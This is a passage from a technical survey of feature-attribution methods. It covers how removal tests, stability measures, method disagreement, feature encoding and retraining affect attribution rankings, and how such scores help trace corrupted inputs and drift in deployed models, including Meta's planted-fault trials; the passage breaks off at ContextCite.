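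Removal tests don't agree well with each other. Tomsett and colleagues compared four attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Filling removed pixels with random colours instead of the average colour changed which of them scored best. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first roughly reversed the ranking of the methods and put the edge detector among the best.

Tomsett and colleagues also measured whether a test ranked the methods in the same order from one image to the next, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The highest value was 0.48, and values below 0.65 are usually considered unreliable. A method that scores best on average may therefore be a poor choice for the case an engineer is checking. They used a single network and caution that their results may not hold in every case.

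### Removing a feature and corrupting it

Removal sets a feature to a value chosen by the tester, which may differ from the value a fault would produce. In the sensor example, blanking $x_1$ alone leaves the output at 16, so it looks unimportant. But if the sensor sticks at 3, the output jumps to 36. Blanking $x_1$ in the faulty record returns the output to 16, and this large change does point to the fault. If $x_3$ wrongly arrives as 0, blanking it changes nothing, as with the default values at Meta.

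A good removal result on clean data therefore doesn't show that a ranking will find faulty data. Testing that requires trials with planted faults. Replacing removed values with realistic ones can bring the removal test closer to measuring the harm $H_i$ if the other features predict the true value, as neighbouring pixels often do. This works less well for a sensor whose readings are unrelated to anything else in the record.

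When the system fills in for an outage with the same default value, any missingness bias is part of the harm. An engineer who computed scores on an MCal-corrected model would underestimate that harm if the deployed model lacked the correction.

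## Do the scores stay the same when they should?

An engineer who plans checks around a top-k list expects to use the list more than once. Between uses, a sensor reading may fluctuate, a colleague may compute the scores with another method, someone may regroup a column of the table, or the team may retrain the model. The list should change if and only if the harm from errors has changed.

### Small changes to the input

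*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) showed that two nearly identical images can have very different scores even when the network makes the same prediction for both. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the paper found that the direction in which the scores change fastest is roughly at right angles to the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, so a steady prediction doesn't mean the scores are steady. The paper traced the problem to the network itself.

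Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, related the effect to the network's curvature, meaning how sharply the output bends as the input changes. A gradient is a slope, so it can change abruptly at a bend even though the output hardly moves. People can therefore deliberately manipulate scores while leaving the output almost unchanged.

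A function with a single bend shows what happens to a top-k list. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(5x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 + 5x_2)$$

which a small ReLU network can compute. The bend lies where the two features are equal. With a reference of $(0, 0)$, the scores on either side of it are:

| | Case (1.01, 1) | Case (0.99, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 6.05 | 5.99 |
| Gradient | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5.05, 1 | 0.99, 5 |
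| Shapley values | 3.05, 3.00 | 2.97, 3.02 |

The output falls by only 1%, but all three methods change which feature they rank first. In both cases, the gradient is correct for errors too small to cross the bend. But raising either feature by 1 increases the output by about 5 in both cases, so for errors of that size the two features should have equal priority, and choosing only one to check is arbitrary. The Shapley values show that the features are nearly tied, but an engineer who sees only the ranks would think their order of importance had completely reversed.

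In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that common stability tests count instability in the network against the attribution method. These tests usually compare an input's scores with those of numerically close inputs. But the network's output may differ considerably between close inputs, and then the scores should differ too. When Kiourti and colleagues added random noise of at most 0.05 to an image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%.

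They therefore count an input $\tilde x$ as similar to $x$ only if it is close in both input and output:

$$\|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho, \qquad |f(\tilde x) - f(x)| \le \delta$$

Here $f$ is the predicted class's logit, the model's output for that class before conversion to a probability. A method's instability is the average distance between its attribution scores for $x$ and its attribution scores for similar inputs. Those inputs come from an image generator trained separately for each image, which takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

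The comparison used a well-trained and a badly trained network for each of three image collections. An older measure, which uses nearby training images of the same class, ranked Integrated Gradients least stable for a CIFAR-10 network with 84% accuracy but fourth most stable for one with 57% accuracy. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks, which supports the claim that it depends less on how well the network was trained.

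However, the new measure doesn't fully separate the method from the network. The published examples use $\delta = 5$, and raising one logit by 5 multiplies the odds of that class by about 150 if the other logits stay the same. Even a strict limit on the output would not fully separate them, because the two cases in the table above have nearly equal outputs but different correct gradients.

Stability also doesn't make a method faithful, since a method that returned the same list for every case would be perfectly stable. In the experiments of Kiourti and colleagues, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients was less stable and had higher fidelity. They measured fidelity by how well the scores of randomly chosen sets of features matched the effect of replacing those sets. Smoothing can still help if the noise is about as large as the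 errors an engineer expects. For the function above, averaging the gradient over both sides of the bend gives each feature a score of about 3, which removes the arbitrary switch.

Stability is harder to define for text, because a paraphrase changes the features. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) average the cosine similarity of SHAP scores over pairs of texts with the same label, then do the same for paraphrased texts. If the scores are listed in word order, "a wonderful film" and "this film is wonderful" have a similarity of zero even when "wonderful" has the only nonzero score in both, because it is the second word in one and the fourth in the other. Two positive reviews may also praise different things, so a low average doesn't necessarily mean that the scores are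 unstable.

### A different attribution method

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution scores at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most relied mainly on the top features, typically the first 5 to 10, and almost all thought the numerical scores from different methods could not be compared.

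Krishna and colleagues therefore compared top-k lists. For lists $A$ and $B$,

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{k}, \qquad \text{rank agreement} = \frac{m}{k}$$

where $m$ is the number of features that have the same position in both lists. The lists $(a, b, c)$ and $(b, c, a)$ have a feature agreement of 1 and a rank agreement of 0. If the budget covers exactly $k$ checks, only feature agreement matters, but if the money may run out sooner, the order matters as well.

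They tested LIME, the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from sampled combinations of features. Some of the results for text and images were:

| Network and features | Methods compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| News classifier, words, $k = 11$ | Most pairs | Rank agreement below 0.1 |
| News classifier, words, $k = 11$ | Gradient, gradient times input | Feature agreement 0.61 |
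| Photograph classifier, image regions | LIME, KernelSHAP | Feature agreement 0.95, rank agreement 0.85 |
| Photograph classifier, pixels | Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad | Rank correlation 0.001 |

Two lists of 11 words with a feature agreement of 0.61 share about seven words, so there are about 15 different words to check across both lists.

One of the networks for tabular data used seven features to predict whether a court risk-assessment tool would rate a defendant as high-risk. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but Krishna and colleagues used $k = 5$, and two random lists of five of the seven features have an average feature agreement of 0.71. The methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features, where chance produces less overlap.

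On tabular data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients. Agreement between these two pairs was poor, which accounted for much of the disagreement among gradient-based methods. The pairs should disagree, because the first measures how sensitive the output is to each input and the second measures how much each input contributes to the output. The better choice depends on the kind of error an engineer expects.

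Practitioners seldom choose on that basis. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting scores and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. They chose KernelSHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that attribution methods agree more, with developers controlling how much disagreement to allow. This could make the choice of method matter less, but methods can agree on a wrong ranking. In the earlier three-feature example, all four methods ranked $c$ last, although it was the feature most worth checking.

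### A different encoding of the same data

Whoever prepares a table of data decides whether to keep age as a number or convert it to a range. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested such choices in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, using US census survey data from Virginia. They used XGBoost models, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, rather than neural networks, but SHAP scores are defined the same way for both.

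Hwang and colleagues studied a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. When they grouped ages into five or ten ranges and retrained the model, age moved by as many as 20 places in some people's rankings of feature importance. The data have only eight features, but the rankings were much longer because each category of a feature such as race had its own column. Where age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places.

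These shifts may be correct, because the retrained model can respond differently to the same errors. If it receives only whether a person is under 50, recording a 30-year-old as 40 doesn't change its output, but recording a 49-year-old as 51 may change it more than before. The list of inputs to check should therefore come from the model and encoding in use.

The score is misleading if the deployed model still uses exact ages and only the attribution software receives the ranges. Hwang and colleagues give an example in which this moved age from first to fifth place for one person. In a simpler example, four people are aged 30, 40, 40 and 50, and the model outputs each person's age. The average output is 40, so the 30-year-old's age has a SHAP score of −10. If the ages are grouped into "under 50" and "50 and above" and each is replaced with its group's median, they become 40, 40, 40 and 50.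 The average output is then 42.5, and the 30-year-old's score shrinks to −2.5.

An error in the 30-year-old's recorded age would do as much harm as before. The new score is for an output of 40, which the deployed model never produced for this person. A completeness check can catch this mismatch. The average output plus the scores should equal the deployed model's output of 30, but here 42.5 − 2.5 = 40.

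Scores also depend on how categories are defined. In a model that predicted public health insurance coverage, merging White and Black respondents into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. Splitting a field into several columns can also keep it off a top-k list. Five columns with scores of 0.3 each rank below a single feature with a score of 1, although together they total 1.5. A person checks the field in the record, and one wrong entry changes several columns at once, so the field should be scored as a unit. Hwang and colleagues add up the columns' scores. Replacing the whole field and rerunning the model is more direct, and it avoids positive and negative scores cancelling out.

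How software measures distances between cases is a less visible part of the encoding. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) reports that models built with different distance measures can perform similarly yet have explanations that are not interchangeable. It recommends stating the measure whenever reporting a model.

### Retraining with duplicate sensors

Suppose two sensors measure the same temperature, and the quantity to predict is the sum of their readings. Two training runs produce these models:

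$$f_A = 1.8x_1 + 0.2x_2, \qquad f_B = 0.2x_1 + 1.8x_2$$

As long as both sensors read $x$, both models predict $2x$, so no test on such data can distinguish them. But the gradient and the contribution both rank the first sensor higher in model A and the second sensor higher in model B. Each ranking is right for its own model, because if the first sensor reads 1 too high, A's output is wrong by 1.8 and B's by only 0.2.

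A plan for checking model A's inputs can therefore put the first sensor at the top while A is in use. The next model may resemble B, so a plan that must still apply after retraining cannot rely on that order. It can instead list the two sensors as one item, because their scores add up to the same total in both models. Comparing the sensors with each other would also reveal a fault in either one, whichever model is running.

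Real sensors agree only approximately, but this barely restricts the weights. If each reading has a variance of 1 and their correlation is $\rho$, model A misses the target by $0.8(x_1 - x_2)$, so its mean squared error is

$$0.64 \cdot 2(1 - \rho)$$

At a correlation of 0.98, this is 0.026, less than 0.7% of the target's variance. Because accuracy depends so little on which sensor gets the larger weight, chance differences in the starting weights or the training sample can decide it.

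### Why no fixed ranking can fit every retrained model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that a ranking of correlated features cannot be faithful, stable and complete if training can produce models like A and B. Their theorem concerns global importance. A faithful ranking puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ is more important in the model. A stable ranking is the same for every model that training might produce. A complete ranking orders every pair of features without ties. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to whether scores add up to the output.

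To prove this, let $j$ be more important than $k$ in one model and less important in another. A complete ranking must put one above the other, so suppose it puts $j$ first. Because the ranking is stable, it also puts $j$ first for the second model. But faithfulness to the second model requires $k$ first, which is a contradiction. Unlike the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, this theorem holds even when each model's scores are entirely correct.

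How often the theorem matters depends on how often retraining reverses the order of two features. Caraker and colleagues argue that when two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure favours neither, each order should occur half the time. Correlation alone isn't enough to make the order unstable. In a set of loan records, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and the ranking was stable.

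Their survey of 77 public datasets used XGBoost, so its results are about tree models. They trained 20 models per dataset with different random seeds and examined the pairs of features with correlations above 0.5. A pair's flip rate was the fraction of models that ranked the two features in the less common order. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair had a flip rate above 10%. This share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

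The survey shows that reversals are common, but it doesn't establish a minimum. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models often fail to reveal a pair whose true flip rate is just above 10%. However, they also calculate that a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of appearing unstable. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they were independent, it would count as unstable about 90% of the time.

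Scores for single cases can be just as unstable. In simulated loan applications with five correlated income features, 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants had a different top-ranked reason depending on which of 25 XGBoost models supplied the scores.

The evidence for neural networks is narrower. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, 87% of the 435 feature pairs had flip rates above 10% across 20 small networks, compared with 37% for XGBoost. Because the networks' SHAP values were estimates, Caraker and colleagues also recomputed them 20 times for one unchanged network. Only 11% of pairs then had flip rates above 10%, and 4% when the estimates used more background data, so estimation did not cause most of the instability. Some of it may have come from the test data, which changed with the seed. In the XGBoost experiment, fixing the test set reduced the number of unstable pairs from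 162 to 102.

### Averaging over models

The remedy in *The Attribution Impossibility* is to train $M$ models, average each feature's importance across them, and report a tie when two features can't be separated. If $\Delta$ is the average gap in importance between two features and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap from one model to the next, averaging shrinks the standard deviation to $\sigma / \sqrt{M}$. Keeping the chance of a wrong order at 5% takes about

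$$M = 2.71\, \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. In tests on artificial data, averaging 25 XGBoost models reduced flip rates from between 16% and 19% to between 3% and 4%.

Pairs of nearly equal importance need far more models. Two measurements of tumour size in the breast cancer data have a correlation of 0.98, and for them the formula gives about 120. Their flip rate hardly improved at first:

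| XGBoost models averaged | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 45% | 44% | 45% | 30% | 0% |

The final zero is not evidence of stability, because Caraker and colleagues trained only 50 models and so had no second average of 50 to compare with the first.

Exactly interchangeable features need a test for ties, because a finite average will rarely be equal. Suppose five training runs of the duplicate-sensor model produce A three times and B twice. The average weights are 1.16 and 0.84, which seems to favour the first sensor. To test the difference, divide its average by its standard error:

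$$Z = \frac{|\bar\phi_1 - \bar\phi_2|}{s / \sqrt{M}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference across the models. Here $Z$ is about 0.4, far below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the sensors should share a place on the list.

Averaging requires $M$ training runs and $M$ sets of scores, which is easy for small tables but may be infeasible for a large network. The average score also describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may not match the deployed model. If model A is deployed, an average score of 1 for each sensor understates the harm from an error in the first sensor by almost half. A team that has trained all the models could instead deploy the average of their predictions. With equal numbers of A and B, this average is $x_1 + x_2$, so an error of 1 in either sensor changes the output by 1, and the tied scores are correct.

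### Retraining deep networks on biological data

Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, studied networks that combine measurements of several kinds of molecules from the same cells. In the main experiments, the networks used protein and metabolite levels from lung cells to predict whether the cells were infected with influenza. The researchers trained each network design ten times, with different random starting weights and different random dropout, which switches off some neurons during training. When they ranked the molecules using DeepSHAP, some that were among the most important in one run fell below the median in another.

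They also added up to 4,000 columns of random noise to the 138 metabolites. The more noise they added, the less the ranking of the real molecules resembled the original. In one design, giving more neurons to the noisy part of the network and fewer to the protein part kept the ranking steadier, but accuracy fell. In a design with larger layers, the same adjustment made the ranking less steady.

This dataset had only 60 samples and about 5,000 molecules, so many different networks could fit it. The experiments don't separate the effect of correlated molecules from that of having so few samples, and networks trained on more data may give steadier scores. Claborne and colleagues advise computing scores from several training runs and checking how much each molecule's rank varies.

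Unstable lists can still be useful for prediction. On a second dataset, with four classes of cells, Claborne and colleagues trained random forests on only the top tenth of molecules, as ranked by each of two network designs. The forests scored 0.75 and 0.71 on a standard measure of accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The corresponding networks, using all the molecules, scored 0.71 and 0.76. A biologist who wants a small set of predictive molecules might accept a list from any run, but an engineer deciding which measurements to repeat needs the list from the network in use, because another run's list may leave out molecules that network depends on.

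## Checking the data a deployed model receives

Vishnampet and colleagues at Meta tested whether score-guided checking finds bad data. They corrupted features of an advertising model in 11 ways and counted how many of the corrupted features reached the top-30 list that an engineer would receive.

### How Meta ranks the features

Meta monitors the model's calibration, which is the number of engagements (such as clicks) the model expected divided by the number that occurred. The search begins when this ratio is far from 1. The software samples cases from the abnormal period and from the same hour on the previous day. Comparing with the hour just before gave noisier results because some features follow a daily cycle. One saved copy of the model, trained on neither sample, scores both, so retraining can't cause a difference between them.

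Let $p_i$ be the prediction for case $i$, and $\tilde p_{ij}$ the prediction after feature $j$ has been set to its default value. The attribution score is

$$w_{ij} = \begin{cases} \log \dfrac{\tilde p_{ij}}{p_i} & \text{if } p_i \ge t \\[2ex] \log \dfrac{1 - \tilde p_{ij}}{1 - p_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The formula uses the threshold $t$ in place of the true outcome, which arrives too late to use. It is modeled on the usual training loss, which barely changes when a prediction that is already nearly right moves a little. If replacing a feature lowers a prediction from 0.10 to 0.05 and $t$ is higher than both, the prediction halves but the score is only $\log(0.95/0.90) = 0.054$.

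The importance $I_j$ of feature $j$ in a sample is the median size of its nonzero scores multiplied by its coverage, the fraction of cases in which the score isn't zero. Half of each sample comes from all the items the model considered and half from the items it displayed, because people's reactions to displayed items become the next training data. The list ranks features by the size of the change in importance, $|I_j^{\text{abnormal}} - I_j^{\text{normal}}|$.

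The comparison method needs no extra runs of the model. It calculates the correlation between each feature and the prediction in both periods and ranks features by how much that correlation changed.

### Eleven planted faults

The first ten faults were simulations on the same data. The eleventh reproduced a real fault that Meta's engineers had already traced.

| Fault | Features corrupted | Average change in prediction | Found by score change | Found by correlation change |
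|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Numerical feature doubled | 1 | −0.78% | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Numerical feature cubed | 1 | −7.28% | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Categorical feature stuck at one wrong value | 1 | +9.27% | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Random features set to default in all cases | 3 | −5.33% | 2 | 1 |
| 5. Random features set to default in half the cases | 3 | −5.23% | 1 | 3 |
| 6. Two important and two unimportant features set to default in all cases | 4 | −8.01% | 2 | 0 |
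| 7. Two important and two unimportant features set to default in half the cases | 4 | −6.42% | 2 | 1 |
| 8. Random half of a list of IDs missing | 1 | +0.12% | 1 | 0 |
| 9. Most recent half of a list of IDs missing | 1 | −0.02% | 1 | 0 |
| 10. All weights in a list of IDs set to zero | 1 | +0.24% | 1 | 1 |
| 11. Two encoded embeddings corrupted | 2 | −8.81% | 2 | no result |

The score-based list contained 15 of the 22 corrupted features, a recall of 68%. The correlation list contained 7 of 20, or 35%, excluding fault 11. On the ten faults tested with both methods, the score-based list contained 13 of 20, or 65%. If the model had about 1,000 features, a random list of 30 would contain about 3% of the corrupted features on average.

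Vishnampet and colleagues also counted how often a list contained at least one corrupted feature, because features that fail together usually have a common cause and finding one leads to the rest. Lists based on attribution scores contained one for all 11 faults, and lists based on correlation contained one for five of ten.

In faults 6 and 7, the scores found two of the four features each time and missed the unimportant ones. When a feature stops arriving altogether, all its scores become zero, so the change in its importance equals its former importance. For complete outages, ranking by change is therefore the same as ranking by former importance, which is why unimportant features can't rise far in the ranking and are missed. Missing them matters little, because a total outage of a feature in the less important half changed the average prediction by 0.12%, and by 1% at most.

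A partial outage is harder to find, because losing half the values roughly halves both the coverage and the change in importance. This may be why the scores found two of three features in fault 4 but only one of three in fault 5. Correlation found all three in fault 5, and the paper doesn't explain why. If all three features were missing from the same half of the cases, they would have taken their default values in exactly the cases where the prediction fell. That would shift all three correlations, even for a feature with no effect of its own. But correlation found only one feature in four in fault 7, which had the same design, so its success in fault 5 may have been luck.

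Fault 11 shows why the ranking uses the change in importance rather than its level. Both features were embeddings, lists of numbers produced by another model, and their importance before the fault was only 0.0029 and 0.0082. The corruption made the decoded numbers about 30,000 times larger, importance rose to 0.6282 and 1.1794, and the two features took the top two places in the ranking. An engineer who chose which feeds to watch by their normal scores would have ignored both, yet the fault lowered the average prediction by 8.81%. A feature's normal importance estimates the harm from an outage, but not from a value thousands of times outside the usual range. Meta later added a step to the model that rescales such inputs.

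Eleven faults are a small sample, and Vishnampet and colleagues chose them rather than selecting them at random. Even with randomly selected faults, a method that succeeds only 76% of the time would succeed on all 11 about 5% of the time. Each score-based list named 30 features, of which at most two were corrupted, so at least 28 were false leads. Every trial included a corrupted feature, but the procedure would also list 30 features when predictions go wrong because people's behaviour has changed and no feature is corrupted.

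That last weakness probably explains why the method did badly as an alarm. Meta tried computing the importance continuously and alerting engineers to large changes, but too few of the alerts pointed to corrupted features, because changes in user behaviour and in the labels also moved the scores. The engineers kept the continuous scores for tracing problems they already knew about. The scores found faults 8 to 10, but calibration alone would hardly have prompted anyone to look for a problem, because these faults changed the average prediction by at most 0.24%.

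### Attributing the error instead of the output

Meta's formula uses absolute values, so a feature keeps the same importance if its scores flip from 0.3 to −0.3. Vishnampet and colleagues consider such flips uncommon, but mixing up two labels can cause one. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) caught a fault of this kind by attributing the model's loss, the measure of its error. Meta attributes the model's prediction instead.

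Suppose a model predicts how long an operation will last from the room it takes place in. Operations last 120 minutes in room 6 and 80 minutes in room 13, and each room has the same number of operations. The average prediction is then 100 minutes, and the room contributes 20 or −20 minutes to each prediction. If someone swaps the room labels, the contributions are still 20 and −20 but go to the wrong operations, and the room's importance doesn't change.

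We can also attribute the squared error. If the room is unknown, the error for a 120-minute operation averages $(0 + 1600)/2 = 800$ over the two possible predictions. With the correct label, the error is 0, so the room's score is −800, meaning it reduces the error. With the swapped label, the model predicts 80 minutes, so the error is 1,600 and the score is +800.

Lundberg and colleagues tried this on hospital records of 147,000 procedures with 2,185 features. They trained a model on the first year and treated the next three years as deployment. They swapped the labels of rooms 6 and 13 from two-thirds of the way through the records onward. The swap was not apparent in the overall error, presumably because the two rooms accounted for a small share of procedures, but the loss score for room 6 rose clearly when the swap began.

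The same plots also revealed a fault that the researchers had not introduced. The loss score for general anaesthesia spiked soon after the deployment period began, and the researchers traced the spike to a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's electronic records. A third plot showed that the feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, gradually went from improving the model's predictions to worsening them. These records were correct, but changes in technology and staffing had altered how long the treatment took, so an engineer would have needed to retrain the model instead of correcting the data.

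The model consisted of decision trees, but the calculation also works for a neural network, where the Shapley values would usually be estimates. The need for true outcomes is a greater limitation. A hospital knows how long an operation took by the end of the day, but for a model that predicts kidney failure within four years, the loss scores would arrive four years late. The three plots also don't show how many of the other features would have raised false alarms.

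### Alarms for attribution drift

Commercial services offer a standing alarm that needs no outcomes. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe a service that compares the ranking of features by SHAP score in the training data with their ranking in deployment. Let $a(f)$ be the score of feature $f$ in training, $f_1, \dots, f_m$ the features in their training order, and $f'_1, \dots, f'_m$ the same features in their deployment order. The service calculates the normalized discounted cumulative gain, a measure borrowed from the evaluation of search engines:

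$$\mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f'_i) / \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f_i) / \log_2(i+1)}$$

The score equals 1 if the order of the features hasn't changed since training, and the service raises an alert when it falls below 0.9. A logarithm in its formula gives the top places more weight, so the score falls further when a feature that scored high in training drops than when a minor one drops equally far.

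Take three features with training scores of 10, 8 and 1:

| Event in deployment | Training scores in the new order | NDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top feature stops arriving | 8, 1, 10 | 0.88 | Yes |
| The top two features change places | 8, 10, 1 | 0.95 | No |
| The bottom feature stops arriving | 10, 8, 1 | 1.00 | No |
| A fault makes the top feature's scores 100 times larger | 10, 8, 1 | 1.00 | No |

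The last row shows a serious gap. The formula uses the sizes of the training scores but only the order of the deployment scores, so a fault in the most important feature can go unnoticed if it makes that feature even more influential. Meta's ranking by change would put that feature first. The Amazon service can also monitor the scores of individual features, which would close the gap. Nigenda and colleagues present attribution drift as an early sign of falling accuracy, but their quantitative tests cover when to retrain and the cost of collecting data, and their case study covers bias alarms.

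Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, doubt that alarms based on attribution scores reliably indicate a fall in accuracy. An important feature can shift in a way that the model tolerates, and the attribution method may produce erratic scores on unfamiliar data. An alarm also doesn't explain why accuracy would fall.

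To test whether changes in attribution scores show which corrupted inputs harm a model, researchers corrupted images from four collections in eight ways, such as adding fog, speckles or a zigzag line. For each image they calculated how much each pixel's score had changed, then undid the corruption in parts of the image and measured how much the model's loss recovered. If changes in score pointed to harm, they would be strongly correlated with the recovery in loss. The average correlation was 0.10 or less in 24 of the 32 combinations of collection and corruption, and the highest was 0.32. On four tables, the researchers replaced a quarter of the values in one column with the column's average. The correlation between that column's change in score and the change in loss ranged from −0.13 to 0.10.

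These results don't contradict Meta's. Decker and colleagues tested whether the change in a score predicts the size of the harm in a single case, whereas Meta's engineers aggregated thousands of cases to find which feature was broken. Decker and colleagues' test also puts score changes at a disadvantage because they are unsigned, so they can't show whether replacing a value raised or lowered the loss.

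Decker and colleagues' own method brings the loss in without needing new labels. It pairs each deployed case $x$ with an earlier case $x'$, choosing the pairs so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, and assumes that $x$ has its partner's label $y'$. It then calculates Shapley values with

$$v(K) = \ell\left( f(x_K,\, x'_{\bar K}),\; y' \right)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, the features in the set $K$ have their deployed values, and all the others have the partner's. A feature's score is its share of the loss that the shift has caused. In effect the reference value is a guess at what the feature would have been without the fault, which is what a checker wants.

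On the images, the correlations with the real change in loss rose to between 0.25 and 0.82. On the tables, they were mostly weak, at 0.12 or less in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and model and 0.43 in the eighth. The pairing suits camera faults, which alter every image in much the same way and don't change the label. The method would fail on the atrial fibrillation example, where the relationship between the records and the outcome had changed.

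Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, replace the ranking with a simple classifier trained to distinguish the SHAP scores of held-out cases from those of new cases. If the classifier does no better than chance, the deployed model is using its inputs as before. Otherwise, the classifier's coefficients indicate which features have changed.

Comparing the distributions of attribution scores can reveal changes that a check of each column would miss. In one simulation, the target was the product of two features, and the correlation between them rose from 0 to 0.2 while each feature's own distribution stayed the same. Tests on the individual features found no significant difference (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but the distributions of the scores clearly differed. In another simulation, the researchers shifted a column that was unrelated to the target. The scores did not change,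 so the method avoided a false alarm that a data quality check would have raised.

A third example supports the scores less than Mougan and colleagues suggest. The model is $f = x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1$ between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2, and in the new data the two ranges are swapped. The distribution of the scores changes but that of the predictions doesn't, so the paper counts this as a change detectable only from the scores. But if a pipeline had swapped the two columns, an engineer who responded to the alarm would be investigating a harmless fault, because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum and every prediction would still be right.

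Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that without labels their method can't predict a loss of accuracy or detect a change in the relationship between features and outcome. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) explains a decline differently, using a second model that predicts how uncertain the first one is.

### Measuring the effect of errors directly

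An engineer can also skip the scores, put errors into a feature, and measure how the predictions change. In the Meta table, doubling a numerical feature changed the average prediction by 0.78%, while cubing one changed it by 7.28%. A single importance score per feature can't show this difference between kinds of error.

Maurino (2026), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile*, does this systematically for training data. The procedure corrupts 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the values in one feature or in a group of correlated features, trains a model on each version, and tests it on clean data. It also covers duplicated records and wrong labels. The main summary is the average change in performance relative to the clean baseline $p_0$:

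$$\mathrm{AEPC} = \frac{1}{p_0\, e_{\max}} \int_0^{e_{\max}} \left( p(e) - p_0 \right) de$$

Here $p(e)$ is the performance at error rate $e$. A value of −0.10 means the model lost a tenth of its baseline performance on average. The profile also includes the correlation between error rate and performance, and the slope of each rising or falling stretch of the curve.

Maurino applied it to 14 kinds of classifier and two datasets, repeating each setting 30 times. In one dataset, of 12,330 visits to an online shop, the classifiers predicted whether the visitor bought something. Only 44 of 728 combinations of classifier, error type and feature had a statistically significant effect above 5%. In the other dataset, of 1,000 credit records, 77 of 980 combinations did. A linear classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates its weights after each example, accounted for 81 of these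 121 combinations.

Oddly, the errors improved performance in 40 of the 44 combinations on the shopping data and in 86% of those on the credit data. Maurino suggests that outliers sometimes make the rarer class easier to separate. Performance also rose and fell as the error rate increased. With outliers in the time spent on administrative pages, the gradient-descent classifier improved up to an error rate of 60% and then collapsed. With outliers in the same feature, a small neural network got sharply worse up to 40% and had almost recovered by 80%.

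The comparison with importance scores is informal. In a random forest, the web-analytics measure "Page Values" had an importance of 0.383, and no other feature exceeded 0.09. Errors in each of the two most important features produced six of the 44 significant effects, but errors in the month, the weekend marker and the time on administrative pages also had large effects despite those features' low importance. Maurino concludes that importance measured on clean data may understate the damage from errors in minor features. That agrees with fault 11 at Meta, but it is weak evidence about attribution scores, because the importance came from a random forest and most of the damage occurred in a different classifier.

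The profile also measures the effect of errors in training data, which change what a model learns, whereas an operator needs to know how errors in live data change a finished model's outputs. The equivalent test for live data is to corrupt the deployed model's inputs, which takes far less compute because it requires no retraining.

For a team deciding which column of training data to clean next, the slope at the current error rate matters more than the average over the whole curve. The team rarely has the clean data from which the profile starts, but it can add errors to the data it has and extrapolate backwards. Suppose that corrupting another 10% of column A lowers the F1 score by 0.020 and correcting 10% would take four hours, while the figures for column B are 0.012 and two hours. If the curves are straight, cleaning raises F1 by 0.005 an hour in A and 0.006 in B, so the team should clean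 B first, even though errors in A lower F1 more. It should measure again after each batch. The extrapolation can get even the sign of the effect wrong if a curve changes direction, as in Maurino's results.

### Which passages shaped an answer

When a language model answers a question from documents, its inputs are passages that a person can read, and attribution scores can show a reader which ones to check before trusting the answer. These scores differ from citations because they identify text that caused the model to write a statement, whereas a citation identifies text that supports it. If the model misread a table, no passage supports the statement, but the reader needs to see the table that caused it.

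Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, score sentences by removal. The software deletes a random half of the sentences, measures the probability that the model would still produce the original statement, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits a linear model:

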